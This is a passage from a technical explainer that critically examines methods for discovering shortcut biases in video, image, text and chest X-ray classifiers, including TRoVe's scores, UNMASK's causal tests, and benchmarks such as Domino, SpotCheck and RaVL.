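The model labeled all six misclassified tree videos "climbing tree". Suppose each video has one tree frame in the cluster. Given only that frame, the model assigns "climbing tree" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for the six videos. The SBS is the average, 0.6, so the TRoVe score is 1.0. If the first video had six frames at 0.9 instead of one, the SBS would rise to 0.74.

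The table adds two other clusters from the same 40 videos.

| Feature | Correct with it | Correct without it | ECS | SBS | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trees | 4 of 10 | 24 of 30 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Darkness | 3 of 10 | 25 of 30 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Playground | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

Darkness has the largest effect on accuracy, but a dark still frame rarely produces the same wrong answer as the video. The model probably fails because the person is hard to see, and there is little sign that it treats darkness as evidence of some other action. Better training data or a brighter picture might help.

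The playground has the opposite pattern. When the model misclassifies a playground video, it usually makes the same mistake from a single frame, but it is no less accurate on playground videos than on others. It may have learned to associate playgrounds with another action but use the movement to classify most of these videos correctly. This association does little harm in the validation set but could do more where the movement is harder to see.

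### Small groups and many comparisons

Ten videos are not many. If p₁ and p₂ are the accuracies in groups of n₁ and n₂ videos, the standard error of their difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

For the trees, the standard error is √(0.024 + 0.0053), or about 0.17. A rough 95% interval for the ECS therefore runs from 0.06 to 0.74, which includes values below the cut-off of 0.1.

Real groups can be even smaller. The Kinetics400 validation set has about 50 videos per class, and Varma and colleagues split it into one part for finding features and another for testing a repair. In the second part, the top five features for each of three models together appeared in only 17 to 29 videos of the affected classes, or about three to six videos per feature.

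If the split was even, TRoVe had about 25 videos per class to search. Suppose a model gets 20 of them right and a cluster contains frames from only two of the 25. Even if the feature has no effect, there is a one in 30 chance that both videos are among the five errors. The ECS would then be 20/23 − 0 = 0.87, more than twice the score of the trees. With at least 800 clusters and 400 classes, a search will find many such pairs of cluster and class. Neither cut-off sets a minimum number of videos.

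With the weight that Varma and colleagues used in RaVL, the two videos would score 0.87 × 0.16 = 0.14 and the trees 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the trees would rank first. The ECS has no such weight, so rare features and flukes can rank high.

The SBS offers some protection against flukes, because a feature that coincides with two errors by chance may not produce those errors in a still frame. But the fluke's ECS of 0.87 plus an SBS of only 0.05 gives 0.92, close to the trees' score.

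A stricter procedure would test each gap statistically and correct for the number of tests. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) does this for shortcuts in text classifiers. Its classifiers were two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A larger language model proposed shortcuts as short pieces of code, such as a check for negation words in the second sentence. UNMASK used 70% of a sample of 5,000 examples to test whether each pattern was linked to each label, then repeated the tests that found a link on the other 30%.

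Its first step is Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a link at least as strong as the observed one if the pattern and the label were unrelated. The same test can be applied to the trees, with correctness in place of the label. If trees and correctness were unrelated, the model would have a 2.6% probability of getting four or fewer of the ten videos right. This looks convincing for a single test, but not for the best result among 1,000.

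UNMASK therefore applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false discoveries. It sorts the m probabilities from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which the kth probability is no more than 0.05 × k/m. The first k results pass. If the trees had the strongest result among 1,000 pairs, their probability would have to be at most 0.00005, so they would fail by a wide margin.

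A developer cannot simply copy this procedure for TRoVe, because it requires more videos than most classes have. If a feature appears in two of 25 videos, the strongest possible result is that the model gets those two wrong and the other 23 right. Fisher's test gives this a 1 in 300 probability of happening by chance. Among 1,000 pairs, that result would pass correction only if at least 66 others were as strong. Strict correction would therefore discard most rare features along with the flukes. It may make more sense to treat TRoVe's list as leads and collect new videos for the few features that would matter most in use.

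### When the feature is not the cause

Varma and colleagues want to find features whose presence "directly contributes to prediction errors". That is a causal claim, but the ECS measures only an association. In the earlier example where leaves sometimes hid the person on the swing, the ECS for trees would be 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3, even though the trees made no difference when the person was visible.

The way TRoVe assigns videos to clusters can also create misleading gaps. A video belongs to every cluster that contains at least one of its frames, so a clip with many scene changes may belong to six clusters, while a single steady shot may belong to only one. If clips with many scene changes are harder to classify, each error on such a clip will raise the ECS of every cluster it belongs to.

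Other gaps come out too small because K-means splits one feature into several clusters. With 800 or more clusters, it may separate conifers from leafy trees. Suppose 20 of 40 videos have trees, and the model gets 8 of those right and 16 of the 20 without trees. Treating all trees as one feature gives an ECS of 0.4. If the two types of tree form separate clusters of ten videos, with four correct answers in each, the comparison group for each type includes the other, on which the model also does badly. The ECS for each type is then only 20/30 − 4/10 = 0.27. If every video in a class has the feature, there is no comparison group and the ECS is undefined.

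To find out whether a feature causes the errors, someone has to change the feature. Ravuru and Srivastava show how much difference this makes. They had ten patterns after the statistical tests, and first checked whether these were associated with the models' behaviour, using examples where a pattern was present but the usual label was wrong. For instance, they tested whether the model answered "contradiction" more often for non-contradictory sentence pairs with a negation word than for pairs without one. Like the ECS, this check compares examples with and without the feature. All ten patterns passed for both models.

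They then had GPT-4o rewrite examples to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. For each rewritten example, they measured

Δp = probability of the associated label after the edit − probability before it

A pattern counted as a cause if the average probability fell by more than three percentage points and the drop was statistically significant. By this standard, BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns and RoBERTa on six. The other five of the 20 combinations of pattern and model passed the association test but failed the causal one. Three patterns affected BERT but not RoBERTa. Both models had trained on the same examples, so nobody could have learned of this difference from the training data alone.

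The causal test can also miss a real cause. The pattern most strongly associated with its label was "always" or a similar word in the first sentence with "never" or a similar word in the second. The odds of a contradiction were about ten times higher when it was present. The edits did not confirm the pattern for either model, but only 27 examples were available, and the average drop of 7.4 points was larger than for two patterns the test confirmed for BERT. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge the test's low statistical power, though they consider it more likely that the models do not use the pattern. It seems fairer to call the result inconclusive.

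On movie reviews, none of the patterns passed. Words such as "worst" and "excellent" were strongly associated with negative or positive reviews, but removing them while keeping the opinion the same changed BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words express the opinion the model is supposed to recognise. A simpler possible explanation is that an edit that keeps a review negative must keep or add other negative words, and the model may respond to those just as strongly.

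An edit can also change more than intended. When several patterns occurred together, UNMASK usually removed them all at once, so the measured drop is an upper limit on the effect of each one. A person checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 still had the right label.

For video, the same check would mean removing the trees from misclassified swinging clips and measuring whether the probability of "climbing tree" falls. A developer would also need to remove an equally large piece of background without trees, to see how much of the change comes from the editing itself. Editing video this way is much harder than rewriting a sentence, because the software has to fill in the scenery behind a moving person in every frame. TRoVe reduces this work by narrowing hundreds of clusters to a short list of features worth editing.

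### What confidence on a still frame means

The SBS goes beyond measuring association because it records how the model responds to a changed input. However, the change removes the motion and keeps the trees, so the score can show that the model doesn't need motion to give the wrong answer, but not that the trees cause that answer. The person's posture or the rope, which also remain in the frame, might cause it instead.

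Varma and colleagues' argument for the SBS also assumes that still frames contain little evidence about the right answer. The single-frame experiments described earlier suggest that this assumption often fails for video benchmarks, and Cores, Dorkenwald and colleagues (2025) reached the same conclusion in *Lost in Time*. In the invented training data from the first section, 91% of the videos with trees showed climbing, so a well-calibrated model given only a frozen frame of a tree should assign "climbing tree" a probability of about 0.91, even if it relies on movement whenever there is any.

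Such a model could get a high TRoVe score without having a shortcut. Suppose it answers "climbing tree" only when leaves hide the person on the swing. Its ECS is 0.3, as above, and its SBS could be about 0.9, for a total of 1.2, which is higher than the 1.0 for the trees in the worked example.

The videos that a model gets right could help separate the two cases, but the SBS doesn't use them. In the worked example, the model classified four swinging videos with trees correctly. If it also answers "climbing tree" from still frames of these videos, it changed its answer when it saw the whole video, so it can answer correctly despite the trees' influence. If it answers "swinging on something" from the still frames, the trees in those videos may have been less prominent.

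The SBS also has no comparison group. The ECS compares videos with and without the feature, but the SBS is compared only with random guessing, which is very easy to beat when there are 400 labels. For VideoCLIP-XL and the trees, Varma and colleagues checked the model's highest confidence on still frames from misclassified swinging videos. It averaged about 43% on frames with trees, compared with 0.25% for guessing, but the average on frames without trees was within three points of that 43%. The model is therefore confident about still frames in general, so this check gives little evidence that trees have a special influence. A better score would subtract the model's confidence in the same wrong label on similar frames without the feature.

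A model may also have seen few static sequences in training, because people rarely upload videos in which nothing changes. A temporal encoder might treat the lack of movement as evidence of a still activity such as meditating. This would lower the probability of "climbing tree" and make the SBS too low. If the wrong answer were a still activity, the SBS would be too high. Temperature scaling may not correct this, because a temperature that suits ordinary videos may not suit frozen ones.

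The argument for the SBS is stronger for chest X-ray pairs. Two copies of the same scan show no change, and the model can only answer "improving" or "worsening", so 50% for each would be reasonable. A confident answer must come from the appearance of a single scan. Appearance may still be fair evidence to some extent, since a patient with severe pneumonia on the latest scan may be more likely to have got worse than better, but a model given two different scans should compare them.

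### Adding the scores

Because TRoVe adds the two scores, a high value on one can offset a low value on the other. In the worked example, the playground, which has no effect on accuracy, ranks above darkness. A feature with an ECS of −0.1 and an SBS of 0.95 would rank even higher, although its negative ECS means that the model does better when the feature is present. Cut-offs on each score would remove such features but would not change the order of the rest.

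Multiplying the scores would favour features that score high on both. The trees would get 0.24, darkness 0.03 and the playground zero. Varma and colleagues don't explain why they chose a sum. In tests with planted biases, they found that adding the ECS to the SBS clearly improved on the SBS alone. They didn't test the ECS alone because it doesn't specifically target static features. The improvement is a good reason to use both scores, but it doesn't show that adding them is the best way to combine them.

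Terms with equal weights can also influence the ranking unequally. With two labels, an SBS above 0.5 is common because the model splits its probability between only two options. With 400 labels, it may split the probability among several similar ones. Given a frame of a swimming pool, the model might assign 0.3 to "springboard diving" and 0.3 to "jumping into pool". The SBS counts only the label that matches the model's answer to the full video, so the feature would score 0.3 even though the model put 0.6 on actions suggested by the pool. The ranking therefore depends partly on how finely the labels are divided.

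UNMASK has the same weakness at an earlier stage. Ravuru and Srivastava rank patterns by the average of three measures: the strength of the association, the share of the label's examples that contain the pattern, and how reliably the pattern predicts the label. The pattern with "always" and "never" ranked first, although it occurred in only 1% of contradictions and was the only pattern the edits failed to confirm for both models. They conclude that such a score cannot show whether a model has learned a rare shortcut, and that the causal test is meant to determine this.

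### Features that do not form a cluster

All these scores apply only to features that have their own cluster. As with George, a shortcut should leave some trace in the model's own embeddings, but the clusters may instead follow a more prominent difference, such as the scene.

Suppose a frame's embedding is the sum of two perpendicular parts, one for a trampoline and one for the surrounding scene, and the trampoline accounts for 10% of the squared length. Two frames with the same trampoline in unrelated scenes have a cosine similarity of 0.1. Two frames from the same scene have a similarity of at least 0.9, whether or not the trampoline is visible in both. K-means will therefore probably group these frames by scene and spread the trampoline frames across many clusters. The trampoline may still change the model's answer when two labels have nearly equal similarities, as "climbing tree" and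 "swinging on something" did at 0.30 and 0.27.

Dividing each frame into regions, as RaVL does with single images, would help with small objects because the trampoline would then have its own embedding. It would also multiply the number of items to cluster and of comparisons that could produce a gap by chance. TRoVe uses whole frames, which suits backgrounds and large objects better than small details like the letter that misled the COVID-19 detectors. If TRoVe returns nothing for a class, the model may still rely on such a detail as a shortcut.

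## Testing discovery methods on models with known biases

Nobody has a complete list of the shortcuts in a released model. If TRoVe reports that VideoCLIP-XL relies on trees, a developer can check that claim, but can't tell which shortcuts TRoVe missed or how many of its other reports are wrong. Researchers therefore test discovery methods on models they have deliberately biased. They train a model on data in which a chosen feature nearly always occurs with one label, confirm that the model has learned the shortcut, and then check whether the method finds it.

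### Scoring a ranked list

Most of these searches return a ranked list of images. *Precision at K* is the share of the first K images that show the planted feature. *R-precision* is precision at R, where R is the total number of validation images that show the feature.

Suppose trees are the planted feature and 20 of the 200 frames in a validation set show them. If eight of the first ten frames on the list have trees, precision at 10 is 80%. If 12 of the first 20 have trees, R-precision is 60%. A random order would average 10% on both measures. R-precision is also the share of all tree frames that are in the first 20, so it falls if the search finds only some of them, while precision at 10 can stay high.

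A high precision at 10 suggests that a person looking at the first ten images would recognise the feature, though the images may share something more noticeable. Precision at 10 also covers only the list being scored, so a search that returned the trees along with 50 meaningless features could still score 100%.

### Weaknesses that nobody planted

To test Domino against earlier methods, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained 1,235 models with known weaknesses, each on its own sample from an existing collection of faces, everyday photographs, chest X-rays or brain-wave recordings. In 706 models, the weakness came from a correlation between the label and another attribute. In 327, it came from wrong labels in one slice of the data, and in 202, from a slice that was rare in training.

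Domino found 36% of the slices, compared with at most 23% for earlier methods. Eyuboglu and colleagues define success without fixing the required purity, β. They also checked Domino's descriptions of the slices in photographs. For 41% of the correlation slices, its top-ranked phrase was the slice's name or a synonym.

A trained model can have weaknesses that the experimenters did not plant. A face classifier with a planted hair-colour bias might also do badly on blurred pictures. A search that returned the blurred pictures would have found a real weakness, but the test would count it as a failure.

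Eyuboglu and colleagues added 1,603 tests with simulated predictions. Instead of training a model, they generated random predictions that were correct on 40% of the examples in the planted slice and on 75% or 80% of the rest, depending on the type of data. The errors outside the slice therefore have no pattern for a discovery method to find.

A simulated model has no activations, so researchers can't use it to test methods that search a model's own embeddings. Tests on simulated and trained models can also give different results. With simulated predictions on photographs, Domino's precision at 10 was nine points higher with CLIP embeddings than with those of BiT, a network trained only on images, but with trained models there was no difference.

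On the correlation slices, Domino performed worse than simply grouping examples by true label and the model's answer. The invented trees-only rule from the first section shows why this grouping works. All 50 of the rule's errors are swinging clips that it classifies as "climbing tree", and all 50 show trees, so the grouping finds the slice without any image analysis. A new method should therefore have to beat this baseline on planted correlations before its score is given much weight.

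### Several weaknesses in one model

A test with a single planted slice can't show how well a discovery method finds several at once. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, addressed this by generating every image themselves. Their framework, SpotCheck, uses drawings of shapes and text that vary in colour, size and texture, and the model's task is to detect whether a square is present. They planted each slice, such as images with both a square and a circle, by mislabelling all its training images. They trained 100 models with one to three planted slices each. The models were almost always right outside these slices and almost always wrong inside them, so the planted slices were an essentially complete list of each model's blindspots.

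SpotCheck also has a stricter definition of success. A returned group matches a planted slice if at least 80% of its images belong to that slice, and the slice counts as found only if the matching groups together cover at least 80% of it. A search that returned only ten of the 50 swinging clips with trees would pass Domino's test, but SpotCheck would count the slice as missed. The two main measures are:

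discovery rate = share of the planted slices that the search found

false discovery rate = share of the returned groups that match no planted slice

Plumb and colleagues repeated the experiment with photographs of everyday scenes from COCO and lowered both thresholds to 50% because the task was harder. Their own method, PlaneSpot, clusters a two-dimensional map of the model's activations. Spotlight searches for regions of the embedding space with many errors, and Barlow uses a decision tree.

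| Method | Slices found, drawings | False discoveries, drawings | Slices found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |

Every method found far fewer slices in photographs, even with the easier thresholds. Domino also overtook Spotlight, partly because CLIP's embeddings suit photographs better than drawings. Plumb and colleagues warn against using SpotCheck's figures to estimate how well a method works on realistic images.

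All four methods also found a smaller share of the slices as the number per model rose from one to three, often because they merged several slices into one group. Tests that plant only one bias, as most earlier ones did, therefore make a method look better than it would on a model with several.

The false discovery rates are probably too low, because Plumb and colleagues left out models in which a method found nothing and counted only as many of the top-ranked groups as the method needed to reach its discovery rate. They also tuned each method's settings on 20 extra models whose planted slices were known, which a developer with a real model cannot do. Finally, training a model on wrong labels teaches it the wrong answer for the slice, whereas a model with a shortcut has learned a rule that usually works. Plumb and colleagues say it is an open question whether slices planted this way resemble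 natural ones.

### Models without the bias

Every SpotCheck model had at least one planted slice, so the framework does not show what a search reports when a model has nothing wrong with it. *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) included such models in its tests of tools that explain a model's answers, such as heat maps of the pixels that mattered most. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded knee X-rays or recognised dog breeds. The planted feature was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

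To confirm that a model relied on the tag, the researchers added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes and measured how often its answer switched to the class paired with the tag in training. A model counted as biased if more than 85% of its answers switched, and as normal if fewer than 10% did for every planted feature. This test gives stronger evidence than a difference in accuracy between images with and without the tag, because the rest of each image stays the same.

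The heat maps highlighted the visible tag for biased models, but often for normal models too. Adebayo and colleagues measured how similar each map was to an ideal map that highlights only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. With the simplest heat-map method and the dog breeds, the similarity was 0.71 for biased models and 0.76 for normal ones, so a person could not tell from a highlighted tag whether the model used it. None of the heat-map methods reliably revealed reliance on the blurred background.

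They also asked 200 people, half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a model for use. People who had not been told about possible planted features gave the biased model a median rating of 4 without an explanation and 3 with each of three kinds of explanation, so those who saw explanations were less enthusiastic but did not reject it. Among people who had been told, only those using a tool called TCAV rejected it, with a median rating of 2. TCAV measures how much an answer depends on a concept the user names, so it is most useful to someone who already suspects a particular bias.

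Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) reply in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the explanations do contain useful information, even if people can't see it. For each planted feature, they trained 100 biased and 100 unbiased models, then trained a classifier to tell whether an explanation came from a biased or an unbiased model. On images of simple shapes with a small square as the planted feature, the classifier was right about models it had not seen 80% of the time with heat maps and 89% with lists of influential training examples, compared with 50% for guessing.

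This result shows that the information exists, but it gives a developer little practical help. The classifier had learned from 70 models with the same planted feature, so the feature was unknown only in that nobody had described it. A developer who could train 70 models with the shortcut in question would already know what to look for. The unbiased models are the more useful part of both studies because they make it possible to measure false alarms.

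### Weak and strong biases

Tests of RaVL show how much the strength of a planted bias affects the results. Varma and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP models on data in which, for example, a red rectangle usually appeared with the digit nine, or people usually appeared with couches. They kept a model only if the feature changed its accuracy by more than ten points in both expected ways, which left 654 models. In the rectangle example, this meant that the model did worse on nines without the rectangle and worse on some other digit with it.

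The next table shows precision at 10 as the required gap rises from 10 to 40 points. Spurious-Aware Detection is an older method that compares accuracy with and without each feature.

| Required gap | Models | RaVL | Spurious-Aware Detection | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 654 | 61.8% | 20.0% | 21.2% |
| 20 points | 369 | 76.2% | 25.3% | 18.2% |
| 30 points | 234 | 84.2% | 32.1% | 15.5% |
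| 40 points | 168 | 91.1% | 42.0% | 12.5% |

RaVL's score rises by almost 30 points although the method is the same in every row. Test designers can therefore raise scores considerably by keeping only models with strong biases. RaVL's advertised 191% improvement over the closest baseline also comes from this table. It compares RaVL's 61.8% with the 21.2% scored by random order.

Two features of the design made the task easier than it would be in practice. RaVL and the methods compared with it received the correct outlines of the objects in each image. The evaluation data also lacked the correlation, so informative examples that would be rare in an ordinary validation set, such as other digits with a red rectangle, were common.

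An experiment on 171 of the models, using photographs, added the parts of RaVL's score one at a time. Ranking features by the gap in accuracy alone gave a precision at 10 of 21.2%. Giving less weight to gaps that rested on a few images raised it to 40.9%, and adding the score for the model's reliance on the feature raised it to 46.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from the weighting, which TRoVe's ECS lacks.

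### Moving circles

None of these frameworks tests whether a search can find a static feature in a sequence of images. For TRoVe, Varma and colleagues built one that does, using simple animations. Each image is 60 by 60 pixels and shows a blue circle ten pixels wide on a black background. The circle moves north, south, east or west over two, three, five or ten images, and the model has to name the direction.

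The planted feature is a red background, a red rectangle or a red circle in place of the blue one. It occurs mostly in sequences where the circle moves south, so the model can learn to answer "moving south" whenever it sees red. A model that learns this makes errors on sequences with the red feature where the circle moves in another direction. The feature may appear in only part of a sequence, but always in consecutive images.

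Varma and colleagues measured the strength of the link with *Cramér's V*, which is 0 when two properties are unrelated and 1 when each perfectly predicts the other. For a table with two rows and two columns it is

V = |ad − bc| / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here is an invented training set of 1,000 sequences:

| | Red feature | No red feature |
|---|---|---|
| Moving south | a = 240 | b = 10 |
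| Other directions | c = 10 | d = 740 |

V is therefore 177,500/187,500, or about 0.95. With the same totals, a V of 0.7 would mean 194 red sequences moving south and 56 moving in other directions. Varma and colleagues used values of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95. The invented tree videos from the first section have a V of about 0.9.

The validation data has the same correlation as the training data, which makes this test more realistic than RaVL's. In a validation set like the one in the table above, only three or four sequences for each of the other directions would show red, so the search would have few errors to work with.

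Each model uses CLIP's image and text encoders, which stay fixed. Training adjusts only small layers that process each image according to its position in the sequence and combine the results into one embedding. The 101 models in the final test therefore share most of their weights.

Before including a model, Varma and colleagues made three checks:

- A model trained without any red feature had to beat a single-image model by at least 20 points. This confirms that the task requires seeing the circle move.
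- The biased model had to do at least 20 points worse on single images with the feature than on single images without it, for at least one direction.
- For the same direction, its accuracy on whole sequences also had to be more than 20 points lower when the feature was present.

The listed options allow 240 combinations of feature, strength, sequence length and number of red images. If Varma and colleagues trained a model for each, the checks removed more than half of the models. Of the 101 that remained, 42 had a biased background, 46 a biased object and 13 a biased circle colour. The correlation (V) was 0.9 or higher in 88 of them and 0.7 in only one. The direction with the errors was east for 48 models, west for 36 and north for 17.

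### Results on the 101 models

The table shows precision at 10 for each kind of feature. The last two columns are averages over all models, calculated from the published figures and the number of models of each kind. Frame confidence is the older rule by Li and colleagues.

| Method | Background | Object | Circle colour | All models | R-precision, all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 20.7% | 14.3% | 16.2% | 17% | 17% |
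| George | 45.5% | 45.0% | 46.2% | 45% | 36% |
| Domino | 48.6% | 52.2% | 63.1% | 52% | 21% |
| Distilling Failures | 62.9% | 60.4% | 69.2% | 63% | 51% |
| Frame confidence | 61.0% | 97.8% | 58.5% | 77% | 67% |
| TRoVe | 100.0% | 97.8% | 100.0% | 99% | 93% |

TRoVe did best overall, and its precision stayed high regardless of how long the sequences were or how many of their images showed the feature. Frame confidence, the closest competitor, did worse on longer sequences. Varma and colleagues report a relative improvement of 28.6% over frame confidence, and the gap at K = 10 is about 22 percentage points.

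Frame confidence matched TRoVe on objects at K = 10 and was less than a percentage point behind at K = 25. TRoVe's advantage on objects appears mainly in R-precision, where it scored 93% and frame confidence scored 78%. TRoVe's 97.8% at K = 10 is what a method would score if its first ten images were all correct for 45 of the 46 models and all wrong for the other one. If that is what happened, TRoVe almost always either finds the planted feature or misses it completely.

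Domino, George and Distilling Failures score low partly because they rank whole sequences, not single images. Even if such a method ranked every sequence with the feature above every sequence without it, its precision would only equal the average share of images in those sequences that show the feature, which is between 54% and 79% according to the published breakdown. Distilling Failures scored 63%, so it may have ranked the sequences almost perfectly. Its list would still give a developer more images to search through, but the table does not show that it failed to find the affected sequences. Measuring precision on sequences would show whether it did.

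Varma and colleagues also tested the SBS on its own.

| Score used for ranking | Precision at 10 | Precision at 100 | R-precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| SBS | 76.2% | 75.9% | 78.2% |
| SBS and ECS | 99.1% | 98.9% | 93.2% |

At K = 10, the SBS alone did no better than frame confidence, which averaged 77%, so TRoVe's entire advantage there appeared only when the ECS was added. Unfortunately, nobody tested the ECS alone. If it also scored 99%, the SBS would contribute nothing on these models, while a much lower score would be good evidence for combining the two. RaVL's result for the plain gap in accuracy suggests that the ECS alone might do poorly, but RaVL searched more complicated images and added up gaps over several classes, so the results are only roughly comparable.

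### Why the circles may be too easy

The checks selected models with large gaps on the same two properties that TRoVe scores. The check on whole sequences means the planted feature has a true ECS above 0.2, and the check on single images makes a high SBS likely. TRoVe still has to find the red images without labels, so the test isn't circular. But once it has put them in their own cluster, that cluster is almost certain to get a high score. The 99% mostly shows that the clustering works on these images and that other clusters rarely outrank the planted one.

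Clustering is easy here because the images differ in little besides the circle's position and the red feature. The red rectangle covers 6% of the image and the circle about 2%, so TRoVe can find small features when the rest of the image is empty. In real videos, differences in scenery, people, lighting and camera angle would also affect the clustering, making a trampoline of the same size harder to find. SpotCheck's results suggest that the difference could be large, since its methods scored between 26 and 65 points lower on photographs than on drawings.

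The checks also removed the models that would have been most useful for testing the reasoning behind the SBS. A model might answer "moving south" from a still red image but get nearly all red sequences right. Varma and colleagues would have excluded it because red caused few errors. Tests on their models therefore can't show whether TRoVe distinguishes a harmless association from a harmful shortcut. None of the models has a feature that merely accompanies errors, like the leaves that hide a person on a swing.

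Each model has one planted bias, and the scoring uses only the list for the direction known to be affected. A developer would get a list for every label and would not know which to trust. No unbiased model was tested, so the results don't include a false-alarm rate. A precision of 99% on the circles therefore does not mean that 99% of the features in TRoVe's long lists for released video models are real shortcuts.

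The comparison also lacks the simple baseline that did so well in Domino's tests. Most errors on sequences moving east should be red sequences that the model labelled "moving south". Someone could list those errors, look at a few and notice the red without any clustering.

In the Domino, SpotCheck, RaVL and TRoVe tests, the method with the best overall result was always the one that the tests' creators had introduced with them. Domino led in its own tests, came third of four on SpotCheck's drawings and did worse than random order in RaVL's tests. This need not be improper, since researchers naturally design tests around the problem they are trying to solve, so results on someone else's framework deserve more weight. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), for example, tested the method in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings* on SpotCheck and another existing benchmark, and it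 beat earlier methods on both.

### A harder test

A test using the same moving circles could fix most of these problems. It would need models with a harmful shortcut, as well as models in which a red feature has only one or neither of the two properties that TRoVe looks for.

| Model | Red lowers accuracy | Still red image gives the wrong answer | Should the search report red? |
|---|---|---|---|
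| Relies on red instead of movement | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ignores red, but the circle is often hidden in red sequences | Yes | No | No |
| Associates red with south, but follows visible movement | No | Yes | No |
| Trained with red equally common in all directions | No | No | No |

A search that used only the ECS would probably report red for the first two models, and one that used only the SBS would probably report it for the first and third. If adding the scores works as intended, TRoVe should report red only for the first. The difficult case, as with the leaves and the swing, is a model that relies on red only when the circle is hidden, because red would then score high on both.

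The experimenters could settle such cases because they generate the images. They could draw the same sequence twice, with and without red, and record how often the answer changes. This check, which Adebayo and colleagues made with their hospital tag, measures reliance directly. The experimenters could then keep models with small gaps and show how the chance of finding a feature rises with the size of its effect. A developer would then know how weak a shortcut can be before TRoVe is likely to miss it.

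Each model should have several possible features, and the search should not be told which labels they affect. The score would cover everything TRoVe reports after its usual cut-offs, including the number of features it reports for unbiased models. The test would need a fair number of unbiased models, because even if TRoVe raised no false alarms on 100 of them, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%. The comparison should also include the ECS alone, the two scores multiplied, a version that gives less weight to small groups, and a plain list of errors sorted by label and answer.

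The last step would be to plant features in real recordings. Researchers could add a small logo to a few frames of most training videos of one action, or a letter to the later scan in most pairs of chest X-rays labelled "improving", and then fine-tune a released model on these recordings. The model would also have natural shortcuts, the problem that led Eyuboglu and colleagues to simulate predictions. A second copy, fine-tuned on the same recordings without the logo or letter, would help separate planted shortcuts from natural ones. If the search reported the logo or letter for the first copy, it would have found the planted shortcut. Researchers would need to edit the recordings to check any features it reported for both copies.

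## Biases found in released video and chest X-ray models

Varma and colleagues also ran TRoVe on seven released models in which nobody had planted shortcuts. Six of them, VideoCLIP-XL, two sizes of ViCLIP and three versions of XCLIP, classify videos. TRoVe searched part of the Kinetics400 validation set and returned between 36 and 116 static feature biases for each of these six. The seventh, BioViL-T, compares two chest X-rays of the same patient. TRoVe returned four biases when the model had to judge whether pneumonia was improving or worsening.

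Each bias pairs a cluster of similar frames with a label on which the model does worse when such a frame appears. Low accuracy on a handful of videos can be a coincidence, so Varma and colleagues checked TRoVe's findings with a second method.

### From a cluster to a named feature

A person looks at the images in a cluster and names what they share, such as "baby". OWLv2, a detector that finds objects described in words, then looks for babies in every frame of the videos with the affected label. A frame counts as showing a baby if the detector's confidence is at least 0.3. For chest X-rays, the program RadGraph-XL extracts the findings from the radiologists' reports.

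Varma and colleagues then compare the model's accuracy with and without the feature. They also take single frames from the misclassified videos, repeat each one as a static sequence and record the model's highest confidence in any label. They give results for six cases.

| Model | Feature | True label | Drop in accuracy with the feature | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoCLIP-XL | Babies | Sticking tongue out | 15.4 points | Baby waking up, carrying baby |
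| ViCLIP-L | Babies | Sticking tongue out | 27.9 points | Baby waking up |
| VideoCLIP-XL | Trees | Swinging on something | 16.7 points | Climbing tree |
| ViCLIP-B | Children with toy carts | Pushing cart | 23.3 points | Crawling baby, crying baby |
| ViCLIP-L | Swimming pools | Somersaulting | 13.5 points | Springboard diving, jumping into pool |
| BioViL-T | Signs of severe pneumonia | Improving | 16.7 points | Worsening |

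The wrong answers are the most persuasive evidence in this table. When a child pushes a toy cart, ViCLIP-B sometimes answers "crying baby", which fits the child's appearance but not the movement. If the clips were hard to make out, the model would probably confuse the action with other kinds of pushing more often. Trimming the video to the action would not help, because the child is doing the pushing.

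The pool case is less convincing because the answers marked wrong may also be right. Varma and colleagues suggest that TRoVe could help find such doubtful labels. But the somersaulting label probably doesn't explain all of these errors. An answer counts as correct if the right label is among the model's top five, so on the clips it got wrong, ViCLIP-L must have ranked at least five other actions above somersaulting.

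### How much the check can confirm

Varma and colleagues describe no separate data for this check, so it evidently reuses the videos that TRoVe searched. TRoVe selects a cluster because the model does worse on its videos. If the detector finds babies in roughly the same videos, the accuracy gap will appear again whether or not it was a coincidence. The check does show that the gap is associated with babies rather than something else in the cluster. It doesn't show that the gap would appear in new videos, and the result may depend on very few errors. One wrong answer among six tree videos, with none among the rest, would produce a 16.7-point gap.

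Some evidence comes from videos that TRoVe had not searched. Varma and colleagues had set aside part of the validation set to test their repair, and they first measured the original models on it. The next table covers the videos that contain any of a model's top 20 features. The last column is calculated from the published totals.

| Model | Accuracy on affected labels | Accuracy on other labels |
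|---|---|---|
| VideoCLIP-XL | 51.7% of 89 videos | 86.9% of 580 videos |
| ViCLIP-B | 45.3% of 95 videos | 77.0% of 736 videos |
| ViCLIP-L | 71.4% of 98 videos | 77.9% of 768 videos |

TRoVe therefore found combinations of feature and label on which two of the three models also do badly in new videos. The difference is small for ViCLIP-L. However, the two columns compare different actions, and the affected labels may be hard to recognise even without the features. A better test would use the same new videos to compare accuracy on each affected label with and without its feature.

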